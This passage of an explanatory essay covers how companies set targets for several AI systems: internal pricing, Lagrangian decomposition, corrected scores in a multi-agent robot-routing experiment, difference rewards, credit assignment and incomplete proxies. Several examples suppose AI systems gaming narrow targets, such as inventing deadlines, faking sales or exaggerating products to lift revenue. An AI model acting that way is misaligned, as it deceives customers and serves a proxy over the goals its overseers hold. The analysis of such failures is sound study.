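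Another problem is that head office usually doesn't know each product's marginal cost, as Baldenius (2008) notes in *Internal Pricing*, and often gets its figures from the division that makes the product. If the transfer price in the example equals whatever cost the making division reports, the division does best by reporting 60, and the company is back to earning 1,200. Baldenius finds that letting the two managers negotiate is often better, because a negotiated price reflects both what the product costs to make and what it is worth to the selling division. But a division that invests in making the product cheaper or easier to sell then has to share the gain, so it invests too little.

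An AI system could cause this problem without lying about its costs. If a company rewarded a pricing program for the manufacturing division's profit and let it set the transfer price, the program could arrive at 60 by trial and error.

### Prices for a shared resource

Internal prices work better when the parts are linked only by sharing a limited resource. Suppose the shop's search and advertising systems share 10 hours of computing time a day. Search adds £(20*a* − *a*²) to profit if it gets *a* hours, and advertising adds £(12*b* − *b*²) if it gets *b* hours. If the time were free, search would use 10 hours and advertising 6, which is 6 hours more than are available.

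A coordinator can divide the time without knowing either formula.

1. It announces a price per hour, starting at zero.
2. Each system works out how many hours it wants at that price.
3. The coordinator adds up the requests. If the total is more than 10 hours, it raises the price, here by 50p for each hour of excess, and if the total is less, it lowers the price.
4. It repeats this until the requests fit.

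The price rises from zero to £3, £4.50 and £5.25, approaching £6. At £6, search does best with 7 hours and advertising with 3. Together they add £118, compared with £110 if each had 5 hours. The last fraction of an hour is worth £6 an hour to both systems, so moving time from one to the other would gain nothing. The two officials in Milwaukee couldn't make this comparison for their playgrounds.

This is *Lagrangian decomposition*. Mathematically, it removes the 10-hour limit and subtracts a charge from the objective instead. With a price of λ, the new objective is

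(20a − a² − λa) + (12b − b² − λb) + 10λ.

The first bracket contains only search's choice, the second contains only advertising's, and the last term is a constant that neither can affect. The charge has therefore split a coupled problem into two that can be solved separately. This method also takes very little communication. In a version for factories that Luh describes, a coordinator sends prices to machines and parts, and they send back only their solutions.

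Dantzig and Wolfe (1960), in *Decomposition Principle for Linear Programs*, developed a related method for problems in which every cost, gain and limit is proportional to the amount of activity. Their coordinator also sends out prices, and each part replies with the best plan it can find. The coordinator then finds the best mixture of all the plans received so far that fits the shared limits. This mixture gives new prices, the parts propose new plans, and the process ends after a finite number of rounds. Dantzig and Wolfe saw this as a rationale for letting a company's managers make their own decisions.

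But the managers in this scheme have less freedom than it seems. Suppose each hour is worth £5 to search and £3 to advertising, and neither can use more than 8 hours. The best division of 10 hours is 8 for search and 2 for advertising. Advertising wants 8 hours if the price is below £3 and none if it is above. At £3, it gains nothing from any number of hours, so it has no reason to pick 2, and the coordinator has to give it that number. *Hierarchical Decomposition in Linear Economic Models* makes the general point that prices alone usually can't decentralise a linear problem, and that Dantzig and Wolfe's coordinator must also tell each part how to weight its plans. *Decomposition, Pricing for Decentralization and External Economies* shows that in many cases no prices would lead independent divisions to the company's best result.

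All-or-nothing choices cause a more serious failure. Suppose three parts of the shop each have one job to run in the same 10 hours of computing time, and each job must run in full or not at all.

| Job | Hours | Worth | Worth per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | £120 | £20 |
| B | 5 | £90 | £18 |
| C | 5 | £85 | £17 |

The best plan is to run B and C, which fill the 10 hours and bring in £175. No price per hour produces this plan. Any price low enough to make C worth running also makes A worth running, so all three jobs are requested, and together they need 16 hours. If the price rises until the requested jobs fit into 10 hours, only A remains, and the shop earns £120.

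Each price also gives an upper limit on what the shop could earn, and the lowest of these limits is £192. The most the shop can actually earn is £175, and the £17 difference is called the *duality gap*. There was no gap in the earlier example, where the systems could take any fraction of an hour. Roughly, a problem has no gap if it is *convex*, meaning that any blend of two allowed plans is also allowed and does at least as well as the same blend of their results. All-or-nothing jobs and economies of scale break this condition. If the tenth hour is worth more to a system than the first, a small change in price can make its request jump from no hours to all the hours available.

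Mathematicians can sometimes close the gap between optimising the parts and optimising the whole. *Lagrangian dual with zero duality gap that admits decomposition* (Cifuentes, Dey and Xu, 2024) does so by adding constraints that are redundant in the original problem but matter once it is split into blocks. This method requires a full mathematical description of the problem, and a company rarely has one for its customers' behaviour.

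### Correcting each part's score

A price per hour doesn't depend on what a system does with the hour, but many effects between parts do depend on what each part does, like the mismatch between the advertised price and the price on the site. Ilin and Richtárik account for these effects by adding a *correction* to each part's score, so that the score includes each option's effect on the other parts.

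The selling division is a good example. At a transfer price of 60, it can keep its retail price at 80 or cut it.

| New retail price | Change in selling division's profit | Correction: change in making division's profit | Change in company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | −100 | +400 | +300 |
| 60 | −400 | +800 | +400 |

With the correction, the selling division prefers 60, the best price for the company, even though the transfer price is still 60. The correction must differ between options, because adding the same number to every option wouldn't change their ranking. Someone also has to recalculate it whenever another part changes. The difference reward, a scoring method covered in a later section, also counts a part's effect on the whole.

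Exact corrections are rarely available, so Ilin and Richtárik add two safeguards. Their method runs in rounds, with one AI agent or other search program for each part.

1. All the agents start from the same version of the whole plan, which stays fixed during the round.
2. Each agent searches for a better version of its own part, using its corrected score, and returns the best one it finds.
3. A *verifier* puts each proposal into the plan by itself and measures the company-wide loss.
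4. A coordinator adds up the gains for each colour in the dependency graph and accepts the proposals of the colour with the largest total.
5. The agents get new corrections based on what the verifier found, and the next round starts.

Because parts of the same colour share no terms, their gains add up exactly, and the plan never gets worse. But the coordinator discards the improvements of every other colour, so with κ colours it is guaranteed to keep only 1/κ of the total gain.

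The verifier can't replace the corrections. It can reject a bad proposal, but the agent's score still favours bad proposals. If the selling division suggested a price of 85, a verifier would reject it because the company would earn less, but the division's own score would give it no reason to move towards 60.

Ilin and Richtárik prove how fast this method approaches the best possible plan. Let Δ be the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible one. After K rounds, the expected gap is at most

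(1 − α)ᴷ Δ₀ + (B/α)[1 − (1 − α)ᴷ], where α = μq/κ.

Here Δ₀ is the gap at the start, and α depends on μ, q and κ. The best improvements to the plan that each part could make by changing alone must add up to at least μ times the remaining gap. q is the share of the available improvement in its corrected score that an agent finds in one round, and κ is the number of colours. B measures the errors in the corrections and is zero if they are exact.

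The proof is short. Each round closes at least a fraction α of the gap Δ, but wrong corrections can widen it by up to B, so the next gap is at most (1 − α)Δ + B. When this bound is applied repeatedly, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second approaches B/α, the *error floor*.

Suppose μ is 0.6, q is 0.5 and there are three colours, so α is 0.1, and suppose B is 1. If the gap starts at 100, the guaranteed upper limit on it is about 41 after ten rounds and never gets below 10. If each agent searched thoroughly enough to make q equal 1, that floor could fall to 5 at best. Getting below 5 would require more accurate corrections.

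The floor is a worst-case guarantee, so a team can do better than it. A wrong correction does no harm if it leaves the same option ranked first. Ilin and Richtárik tested this on an artificial problem with 48 on-off switches, which they divided among six search programs. Three of the programs had private scores that were highest at exactly the wrong settings. All 2,000 runs with exact corrections reached the best solution, and none of the 2,000 runs without corrections did. Small errors in the corrections made no difference, but larger ones left the runs stuck at an average gap of about 3, and doubling those errors raised the gap to 30. Letting each program search four times as long between rounds hardly changed this.

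### Robots that share a floor

In the main experiment, language-model agents planned routes for nine robots on a 16-by-16 grid with walls. Each robot had its own start and goal and could move one square or wait in each of 48 time steps. The loss was the sum of the robots' arrival times, plus 100 for each collision and a large penalty for each robot that never arrived. Ilin and Richtárik could calculate the best possible plan exactly, which is seldom possible for real work. They had first considered software as the test problem, but well-designed programs keep their modules fairly independent, so strong coupling appears mainly in systems too large to analyse.

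Three agents, all running the open model GPT-OSS-120B, controlled three robots each. Each agent's score covered its own robots' arrival times and any collisions among them. The correction added collisions with other agents' robots to this score, but only for pairs of robots whose collisions the verifier had already detected. From then on, the agent's prompt also included the other robot's current route.

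For comparison, a single agent saw all nine robots and changed one route at a time. In another version, three such agents worked in parallel on the same plan. The table gives results for two maps. Each method had 20 runs per map, except the team without corrections, which had 10. A plan is safe if every robot reaches its destination without a collision.

| Method | Safe final plans | Average gap, map 1 | Average gap, map 2 |
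|---|---|---|---|
| One agent for all nine robots | 39 of 40 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| Three such agents in parallel | 37 of 40 | 18.9 | 21.6 |
| Team, one part accepted per round | 40 of 40 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| Team, best checked combination accepted | 40 of 40 | 5.4 | 12.8 |
| Team, all proposals accepted unchecked | 39 of 40 | 5.0 | 10.1 |
| Team without corrections | 2 of 20 | 313.1 | 181.4 |

Without corrections, the agents did their own jobs well. On the first map they delivered every robot in every run, and without the collision penalties their average gap would have been only 3.1. But each final plan still had between one and five collisions, all between robots of different agents. In 6 of the 10 runs on that map, every robot was soon on a shortest route and no agent had collisions among its own robots. Each agent then had a perfect score on its own part, so none could improve its score, and the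 collisions between agents remained.

In one of the corrected runs, rerouting a single robot was enough to fix such a plan. Two robots with different owners were swapping squares at step 11, which counts as a collision. The agent controlling one of them had detected the collision in an earlier check and moved its robot to another route of the same length. The robot still arrived at step 20, so the agent's own score didn't change, but the company-wide loss (here the loss for all nine robots) fell from 244 to 144, the lowest possible.

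The agents without corrections also got no information about the other agents' robots, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving the correction as a number. It is stronger evidence that agents need to know how they affect each other than that they need to know it as a number. The single agent, which saw everything, did nearly as well as the team on safety and cost less per run ($0.16 against $0.23 on the first map).

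The checks on merging mattered less than the corrections did. When the coordinator accepted every proposal unchecked, the plan got worse in 69 of 333 rounds, but the run kept the best plan it had found, and the final results were about as good as with checks. Checking every combination of proposals and accepting the best one did cut the team's search time by about 30% compared with accepting one part per round. Many proposals clashed in the first round, when nearly every agent changed its routes. Near the end, usually at most one agent still had an improvement to offer, so little could clash. Ilin and Richtárik expect the same pattern in other shared tasks. If they are right, a company can expect the most conflict between parts when it has just handed several of them to new optimisers.

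The convergence guarantee held in every round, but it was loose. On the first map, it allowed an average gap of 254 by the end, when the true gap was 5.9. It was loose mainly because it assumes three colours throughout, as if every pair of agents always interfered with each other.

Ilin and Richtárik tried a larger task, with 18 robots on two floors and six agents. The team met the target on both floors in 19 of 20 runs, while the single agent did so in 9, and the team's median run took half as long. But robots on different floors never meet, so this task is two separate problems. The result shows the benefit of a good split, but not how well a team would do if all 18 robots shared one floor.

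The verifier would be the hardest thing for a company to copy. The robots' verifier gives the exact loss at once, but the shop would need to run an experiment for perhaps two weeks to get an uncertain estimate of how a proposal affects revenue. Four parts with one proposal each give 15 combinations to test. If the parts affect each other only in pairs, 10 tests are enough, one for each part and one for each pair. With 20 parts, this shortcut takes 210 tests, while testing every combination would take more than a million. A verifier also measures only what is in F, so more tests would not protect values that no target covers.

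### When no single part can improve anything

Even with exact corrections and a perfect verifier, a company can get stuck when an improvement requires two systems to change together. Suppose the shop's search and advertising systems both read the product list in an old format. A new format would work better, but only if both systems switch. Ilin and Richtárik give a small example whose losses fit this case.

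| | Advertising keeps old format | Advertising switches |
|---|---|---|
| **Search keeps old format** | 1 | 2 |
| **Search switches** | 2 | 0 |

The shop starts at the top left, with a loss of 1. The loss rises to 2 if either search or advertising switches alone, and falls to 0 only if both switch together. Ilin and Richtárik call this a *single-block trap*, where a block is one agent's part of the plan.

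The uncorrected robots got stuck because their scores left out collisions with other agents' robots, but systems can be caught in a trap even when their scores are entirely right. Search's corrected score correctly shows that switching would make things worse if advertising doesn't switch too, and the same is true of advertising's score if search doesn't switch. Giving the systems more time to look for alternatives can't help, because each has only one and was right to reject it. Even with a thousand alternatives each, they would stay stuck if every alternative made things worse when only one system changed.

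Checking combinations of proposals doesn't help either, because both systems propose to stay as they are, so the coordinator has nothing new to combine. The convergence theorem excludes traps by requiring μ to be greater than zero. In a trap, the parts' separate gains add up to zero but the gap is not zero, so no positive μ works.

In the robot experiment, six of the 40 runs by the team that accepted one part per round ended in a trap, but the traps were mild, all within 3 of the lowest possible loss. A company doesn't know its lowest possible loss, so when none of its AI systems can find an improvement, it can't tell from its targets whether it has reached the best arrangement or is in a trap.

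Ilin and Richtárik suggest some ways out of these traps, which they have not yet tested. Each agent could return a short list of options, including some that do harm by themselves, and the coordinator could test combinations across the lists. Two parts could be put under one agent whenever a round brings no improvement, so that the agent can change both together. A team could also accept a worse plan for a while in the hope of reaching a better one. The team that merged everything without checking did this in effect, and one of its runs on each map still ended in a trap.

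Optimising two parts together means examining many more options. If the shop's search and advertising systems each have 1,000 options, two separate optimisers have 2,000 to examine in total, while a single optimiser for both has a million combinations. The shop can't examine that many for every pair of systems, so someone has to guess which two are limiting each other's results.

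## How should each AI system's target be scored?

Suppose three AI systems at the online shop can each e-mail the same customer. One announces sales, one reminds people about abandoned baskets, and one recommends new products. In a given week the customer is worth nothing to the shop without an e-mail, £10 after one, £12 after two and £9 after three, because the third is annoying. The shop does best if exactly two systems send one.

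Whether that happens depends on how the shop scores the systems. An obvious method is to split the customer's value equally among the systems that wrote. If two have written, each gets £6. The third system gets £3 if it writes and nothing if it stays silent, so it writes too. The customer's value then falls from £12 to £9, but no system gains by stopping.

A *difference reward* instead scores each system by how much worse off the shop would be without it:

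Dᵢ = G(all parts) − G(all parts except i).

| Systems that write | Customer's value | Equal share for each sender | Difference reward for each sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £10 | £10 | £10 |
| 2 | £12 | £6 | £2 |
| 3 | £9 | £3 | −£3 |

When two systems write, each scores 12 − 10 = £2, so both continue. The third would score 9 − 12 = −£3 if it wrote, so it doesn't write, and the shop gets its £12. If all three are already writing, each scores −£3, so they have to stop one at a time, because if they all stopped at once, the customer would be worth nothing again.

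### What a good score has to do

In *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, NASA researchers Wolpert and Tumer set two requirements for the score of a single part. They were looking for ways to run large groups of learning programs without central control.

Their first requirement is that the score is *factored*. This means that if one part changes what it does and the others don't, its score rises whenever G rises and falls whenever G falls. The second is *learnability*, which is how strongly the score responds to the part's own actions compared with everyone else's. Roughly,

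learnability = (change in the score when the part acts differently) ÷ (change in the score when the others act differently).

The simplest factored score is G itself, which Wolpert and Tumer call a team game. It would work in the e-mail example, since G is highest with two senders. But a real shop has many customers, and many other things affect its revenue. Suppose revenue varies by about £50,000 from week to week for reasons unrelated to e-mail, and a better way of choosing e-mails would add £3,000 a week. A system scored on revenue would have to try the old and new ways for more than 2,000 weeks each before the gain clearly stood out from chance.

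*Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, by Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert, compares the team score with stock options. Options give every employee a reason to help the company, but they usually work better in small companies, because employees of large ones can hardly see how their work affects the share price.

A local score, such as a division's own profit, usually makes the effect of a decision easier to see but is less well aligned with the company's goal. The selling division could easily see how its retail price changed its profit, but the price it preferred was bad for the company. The equal share of a customer's value is also a local score, and it too rewards the e-mail systems for doing harm.

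The difference reward is factored because nothing system *i* does can change the second term, which describes the shop without it, so any action that adds £1 to G adds exactly £1 to Dᵢ. The subtraction also removes most of what the other parts earned, which would otherwise obscure the system's own effect. The corrections in the robot experiment also made each agent's score reflect its effect on the others. Wolpert and Tumer call this score the *wonderful life utility*, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like if he had never lived.

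A factored score guarantees only that if no part can raise its own score by changing alone, no part can raise G that way either. The parts can still be stuck in a single-block trap, like the one with the old product format. A difference reward also can't be better than the G it is computed from, and G may leave out things the company cares about.

### Crowded bars and scattered tokens

Wolpert and Tumer tested these scores on a puzzle about a bar. In one version, 60 agents each choose one of seven nights a week to go out. A night with *x* visitors produces *x*·e^(−*x*/3) units of enjoyment. This amount peaks at 1.1 with three visitors and falls as the bar gets more crowded. G is the total enjoyment for the week.

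In the best arrangement, three agents go on each of six nights and the other 42 ruin the seventh by crowding into it. The total is about 6.6, compared with about 3.4 if the agents spread themselves evenly.

If the agents split each night's enjoyment equally, an agent in the crowd of 42 gets almost nothing, and would get 0.26 by moving to a night with three visitors. Others would do the same until the good nights were overcrowded too. With a difference reward, the agent also scores about zero in the crowd, but it stays there because it would score −0.05 if it moved to the quieter night, where a fourth visitor slightly lowers that night's total enjoyment.

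In the experiment, the agents learned by trial and error, and Wolpert and Tumer averaged the results over 20 runs. The team score did badly even though it is factored. The difference rewards did better, by an amount that depended on what replaced the agent in the second term. Removing the agent worked fairly well. Replacing it with an average agent, which in effect counts as one-seventh of a visit to each night, worked better and still worked well when agents went out on several nights a week.

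Any fixed replacement keeps the score factored, because the system can't influence the replacement. The shop could therefore compare its e-mail system with a plain weekly newsletter instead of with no e-mail, which would probably give a clearer signal about which e-mails to send.

*General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* measured how long learning took in an earlier version of the bar experiment. When only one night counted towards G, agents with the team score took 1,250 weeks to reach the best result, more than four times as long as agents with the difference reward. When all seven nights counted equally, agents with the team score took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long. Agents with equal shares got very poor results, which worsened as they learned. When only one night counted, every agent had a reason to go that night, and the crowding reduced the total they shared,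 much as the third e-mail did.

Tumer and colleagues moved the problem to a grid on which agents pick up tokens of different values. Their smallest example has two agents with two moves each. Agent 2 is one step from a token worth 10 and, in the other direction, two steps from a token worth 5. Agent 1 is two steps from the 10 and can't reach the 5.

If each agent is scored on what it collects, agent 2 takes the token worth 10, agent 1 gets nothing, and the total is 10. With a difference reward, agent 2 scores zero for taking that token, because agent 1 would have picked it up anyway. Agent 2 scores 15 − 10 = 5 for taking the other token, so it takes that one, and the total is 15. An advertising system that gets credit for every sale after an advertisement is like agent 2 under the first scoring rule, because it can score well by finding people who were already about to buy.

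With ten agents on 100 squares, agents scored only on their own tokens did worse than agents moving at random, because they all chased the same valuable tokens. Agents given the team score improved slowly, and those given the difference reward came close to the best possible result. With 100 agents on 1,024 squares, the team score was even harder to learn from.

These gaps were much smaller in small groups. Agents that counted only their own tokens got acceptable results when there were very few agents. Wolpert and Tumer's *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* varied the number of agents in bar experiments and likewise found the team score adequate for small groups. A shop's customers behave unpredictably, though, which adds noise that these simulations mostly lacked. Without that noise, a shop with four systems might manage with a team score.

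### Credit in teams of language-model agents

Researchers now face the same problem when they train several language-model agents to work together. One agent might plan, another carry out the plan and a third check the answer, but only the final answer gets a score. *Credit assignment* means working out how much each agent, or each message, contributed.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) compares the team's result with what it would have been without an agent's contribution. The aim is to stop *free-riding*, in which an agent collects reward for its teammates' work. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) does the same for worker agents and gives the planner that directs them a share proportional to their average credit, with negative credits counted as zero. If one worker earns 4 and another −2, the average is 2, the same as if the second worker had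 earned 0. This part of the planner's reward therefore gives it no more reason to avoid a harmful worker than a useless one.

Difference rewards also don't add up to the total. The two e-mail systems score £2 each, although the customer is worth £12. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes using the *Shapley value*, which does add up to the total. An agent's Shapley value is the average amount it adds across all the groups it could join. The paper describes this as a fair division that prevents free-riding.

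A fair division can still give bad incentives. In the e-mail example, a system adds £10 if it joins first, £2 if it joins second and −£3 if it joins third. Its Shapley value is the average of these, £3, so each system gets £3 if all three write and nothing if it stays silent. All three therefore write, as they did with equal shares. The Shapley value may suit a company that wants to report where its revenue came from, but the difference reward is better for guiding a system's decisions.

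AI teams that communicate only in text have an advantage over human departments, because someone can rerun their work. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses reruns to score individual messages.

1. They go back to the point where an agent wrote a message and have it write several alternatives.
2. They let the rest of the team finish the job from each alternative, several times over.
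3. They score each alternative by its average result minus the average result of the others.

They tested the method on a pair of agents solving mathematics problems, one writing a plan and the other the solution. With four reruns per alternative, the method's rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with rankings from a separate set of 16 reruns. The correlation between two sets of 16 was only slightly higher, at 0.73. The correlation was 0.29 for a model trained to predict the value of each message without reruns.

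Pairs trained with these scores solved 82.8% of the problems in a standard test, compared with 74.5% for pairs trained with a team score and 69.3% for pairs trained with a predictive model.

Chen and colleagues score a message by comparing it with others the agent might have written, rather than by deleting it. If the planner's message is blank, the solver reads something it would hardly ever see in normal work and may fail for that reason alone. Using a blank message as the baseline therefore shifts the credit of all the planner's messages by the same amount, which doesn't change which one ranks highest but distorts comparisons between the planner and the other agents.

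Reruns help less when a message has little effect. Chen and colleagues checked how well two halves of the reruns agreed on the ranking of the first agent's messages. The correlation was 0.64 in the team of two and 0.01 in a chain of ten. It was lower in the chain mainly because the first agent's choice of words hardly affected the final answer, and partly because the results were noisier.

The method also requires a record of everything that affects the rest of the run, except chance events that the rerun can draw again. Chen and colleagues offer no guarantee when the outcome depends on an outside world that a text record can't restore. This limit applies to the shop's customers, because the shop can't undo sending a customer an e-mail to see what they would have done without it.

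### Estimating what would have happened

In the bar problem, the researchers had a formula for G. To calculate an agent's difference reward, they removed the agent from the attendance record, recalculated G, and subtracted the result from the original G. They didn't need to predict how the other agents would have reacted to its absence. A company has no such formula, so it has to estimate what G would have been without a given AI system, and a bad estimate can do a lot of damage.

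In *Overcoming Communication Restrictions in Collectives*, Tumer and Agogino studied 100 agents choosing among resources that each worked best with five users. Each agent could see only some of the others' choices, so it had to approximate its difference reward.

One approximation left the unseen agents out of both terms of the score. When each agent could see 70% of the others, results improved at first and then got worse as training went on. Tumer and Agogino write that "the agents learn to do the wrong thing successfully", because the score was easy to learn from but no longer factored, meaning that an agent could raise its own score while lowering the whole system's performance.

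Another approach used the true G for the first term and an estimate for the second. This kept the score factored but left it noisy, and learning soon stalled. For most levels of visibility, the best approach was to estimate the unseen agents' choices from those of the visible agents and use the same estimate in both terms, because many of the errors then cancelled out. Its results were up to 75% closer to the best possible result than those of other scores using the same information.

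The shop would run into the noise problem if it scored the e-mail system by actual revenue minus a forecast of revenue without e-mail. If a heatwave doubled sales of fans and the forecast hadn't allowed for it, the e-mail system would get credit for the extra sales.

A *holdout group* avoids this. It is the randomly chosen group in a controlled experiment that one system leaves alone while everything else goes on as usual. The heatwave affects both groups, so its effect cancels out when they are compared.

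Suppose the shop has 100,000 customers and doesn't send the sale announcements to 10,000 of them. Over a month, the customers who get the announcements spend £12.00 on average and the holdout group spends £11.60. The estimated contribution of the announcements is 40p per customer, or £36,000 for the 90,000 who got them. The shop might also find that customers spent £200,000 after clicking on an announcement, but the experiment suggests that they would have spent most of that money anyway.

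The estimate is rough, however, because spending varies a lot between customers. If the standard deviation is £40, the margin of error is about 83p either way, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of 43p per customer to a gain of £1.23. Even with customers split evenly between the two groups, the shop would need about 160,000 of them to reliably detect a 40p effect. If the announcements are worth 40p per customer each month, holding out 10,000 people also costs the shop £4,000 a month.

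Each system needs its own holdout group. In the opening example, separate groups would show the shop that e-mail is worth £12 per customer when any one of the three systems is switched off, which is £3 more than when all three are running. Each system is therefore doing £3 of harm while the other two run. A single group that got none of the three kinds of e-mail would show only that e-mail as a whole was worth £9 per customer, which looks like a success.

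A two-week holdout misses slow effects, such as customers gradually stopping opening the shop's e-mails. The shop could keep the same people in the holdout for a year, but by then the system might have changed dozens of times, so the result would apply to versions that no longer exist.

The two groups can also affect each other. If announcements sell out a popular kettle, people in the holdout group can't buy it either, which makes the announcements look more useful than they are. The shop's other systems may also react to the holdout. If a customer hasn't had an e-mail lately, the recommendation system may send more of its own. The holdout then measures what the shop would lose after the other systems had adjusted. The shop may want that number when it is deciding whether to switch a system off for good, but it isn't the difference reward in the formula, which keeps the other systems' actions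 fixed.

Some parts are useful only together. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) studies tasks in which a team gets no reward until a minimum number of agents act together. In the shop, a sale might be worth £20 per customer if the pricing system cuts the price and the e-mail system announces it, but nothing if only one of them acts. When both act, each has a difference reward of £20, since removing either one loses the full £20. When neither acts, each would score zero by acting alone, which is another single-block trap.

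A holdout can separate the two contributions only if the shop sometimes runs one system without the other. If its software always launches the price cut and the e-mail together, the shop can measure only their combined effect. It may then make more sense to score the two systems as one part.

### One goal or all of them?

So far G has been a single number, but companies often have many goals, and someone has to decide whether to score each part on all of them. *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2009) used a simulated organisation to compare pursuing every goal at once with pursuing only some.

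Ethiraj and Levinthal simulated an organisation with four departments, 24 yes-or-no decisions and between one and eight goals. Each setting of each decision contributes a random amount between 0 and 1 to each goal, and a goal's score is the average of the 24 contributions. In every period, a department tries reversing one decision and keeps the change only if no goal's score falls. They ran the simulation for 250 periods and repeated it 250 times.

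In the simplest version, where decisions don't affect each other, the organisation reached a score of about 0.66 with one goal and 0.58 with two. With eight goals, it did not improve on its starting score of 0.5.

A short calculation explains these numbers. Reversing a decision has an even chance of helping any one goal, so with *g* unrelated goals the chance that it helps them all is (1/2)^*g*. The two settings of a decision differ by 1/3 on average. The expected final score is therefore

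1/2 + (1/3) × (1/2)^*g*,

which gives 0.67 for one goal, 0.58 for two and 0.501 for eight. With eight goals, only one change in 256 gets through. Making the decisions depend on each other hardly changed this pattern.

Ethiraj and Levinthal tested three ways to handle multiple goals, judging the organisation on the average of all its goals in each case. The organisation could pursue one goal and ignore the rest, give each department different goals, or pursue one goal at a time and switch periodically. The last method resembles the approach of the Japanese machinery maker Komatsu, which concentrated on quality in the early 1960s, on costs from 1965 to 1970, and then on expanding abroad.

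Sticking to one goal, switching between goals and dividing the goals among departments all beat pursuing every goal at once. With four goals, the three approaches did about equally well. With eight, dividing them among departments worked best, but its advantage shrank when the departments depended more on each other, because one department's improvements kept undoing another's. Each switch between goals caused a sharp drop in overall performance, but switching was still better than sticking to one goal when the goals conflicted.

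Some evidence from real companies points to the same drawback. *When Firms Pursue Multiple Goals, Organization Design Is Crucial* describes research by Sengul and a co-author on French manufacturers. Firms tended to improve on a measure when they made it an explicit goal, but they improved less the more goals they had. Pursuing two goals together, such as efficiency and quality, also had a benefit, in that a firm's results on them moved more closely together. Sengul suggests that working on both helps firms find changes that improve both.

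The simulation depends on managers being unable to combine goals into one number. Ethiraj and Levinthal cite considerable psychological evidence that people struggle to do this, and they accept that much of their result would disappear if people could. An AI system can do it easily once someone has chosen the weights. In the simplest version of the model with eight goals, a system that accepted any change that raised the average across all eight would reach an average of about 0.56, compared with 0.52 for a system that pursued a single goal. So if people can agree on the weights, they have less reason to hide some of the goals from an AI system than from a manager.

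Guardrail metrics can still bring back the freeze, since the simulated organisation stopped because no measure was allowed to get worse. If the guardrails are unrelated and every change affects all of them, each new one halves the share of changes that pass. The effect should be weaker in a real shop, where most changes barely affect most measures, but a company that turns every goal into a guardrail may leave its AI systems able to change almost nothing.

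## What is lost when a target leaves something out?

One of the three overall objectives of Emery's firm was a good name in the community. Managers can divide a return on capital among departments fairly easily, because every department earns or spends money. A good name is harder to divide, because every department affects it but usually none has a measure of it.

The online shop has the same problem with its customers' trust. The search system can sell the top places on the page to suppliers, the advertising system can exaggerate what products do, the pricing system can raise a price just before a "sale", and the e-mail system can invent a deadline. Suppose each trick adds £10,000 to this quarter's revenue and costs the shop £16,000 in later orders from customers who feel cheated. If the targets cover only this quarter, all four systems will use their tricks, and the shop will gain £40,000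 this quarter but lose £64,000 later.

Looking further ahead wouldn't be enough to stop this. Suppose the shop scores each system on its own part of the revenue over several years, and a loss of trust hurts all four parts equally. A system that uses its trick gains £10,000 and loses only £4,000, because the other three parts bear the remaining £12,000. So it still uses the trick, and when all four do the same, each gains £10,000 and loses £16,000. A single manager with the same foresight would have refused all four tricks, so the division causes the loss here. Economists call this the *tragedy of the commons*, after herders who share a pasture and each add too many cattle.

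A difference reward would charge each system the full £16,000, but only if G includes later orders.

The company can't avoid such omissions by giving a system the broad goal itself. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* makes this point about social media, where a goal such as keeping users entertained doesn't help a system decide which post to show someone now. The system needs a number narrow enough to use, and that number will probably miss something.

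### Two values out of four

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out what happens when an optimiser pursues an incomplete target for a long time. In their model, people value several attributes of the world and want more of each, but a limited resource forces trade-offs between them. People give the AI system a proxy that counts only some of these attributes, and each of the others can fall to a minimum level.

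Their example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). The true value is A + B + C + D. Users have limited attention and the page has limited space, so the squares of the four numbers cannot add up to more than 100. The designers leave out diversity and well-being, which are harder to measure, and use A + B as the proxy.

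Suppose the feed starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and no attribute can go below zero. The system might then take the feed through these stages.

| Stage | A | B | C | D | Proxy (A + B) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

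The proxy rises at every stage, while the true value rises, levels off and then falls. The last stage raises the proxy by only 1% but cuts the true value by 12%. A company that watched only the proxy would see slower and slower progress, and might well respond by optimising harder.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turn using an attribute's *sensitivity*, which is the value people gain from a little more of the attribute divided by the resource that increase uses. In this example, the sensitivity of an attribute at level *s* is 1/(2*s*). At the start, revenue has three times the sensitivity of diversity, so giving up some diversity for revenue is a good trade. By stage 3, diversity has seven times the sensitivity of revenue, but the system keeps making the same trade because its target leaves out diversity.

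If the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its floor. If one were above its floor, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

The model's main theorem gives the conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually drives the true value below any level, however low.

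- Trade-offs must eventually turn bad in every direction. Formally, for every level *u*, the states that the resource limit allows and that are worth at least *u* must form a *compact* set. Roughly, nobody can keep changing the world in one direction forever without breaking the limit or falling below *u*. Steadily diminishing returns on every attribute are enough to ensure this in simple cases.
- At least one omitted attribute must have a low enough floor.

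The theorem doesn't depend on how the optimiser works. In the table, the floor of zero is what stops the fall at 14.1.

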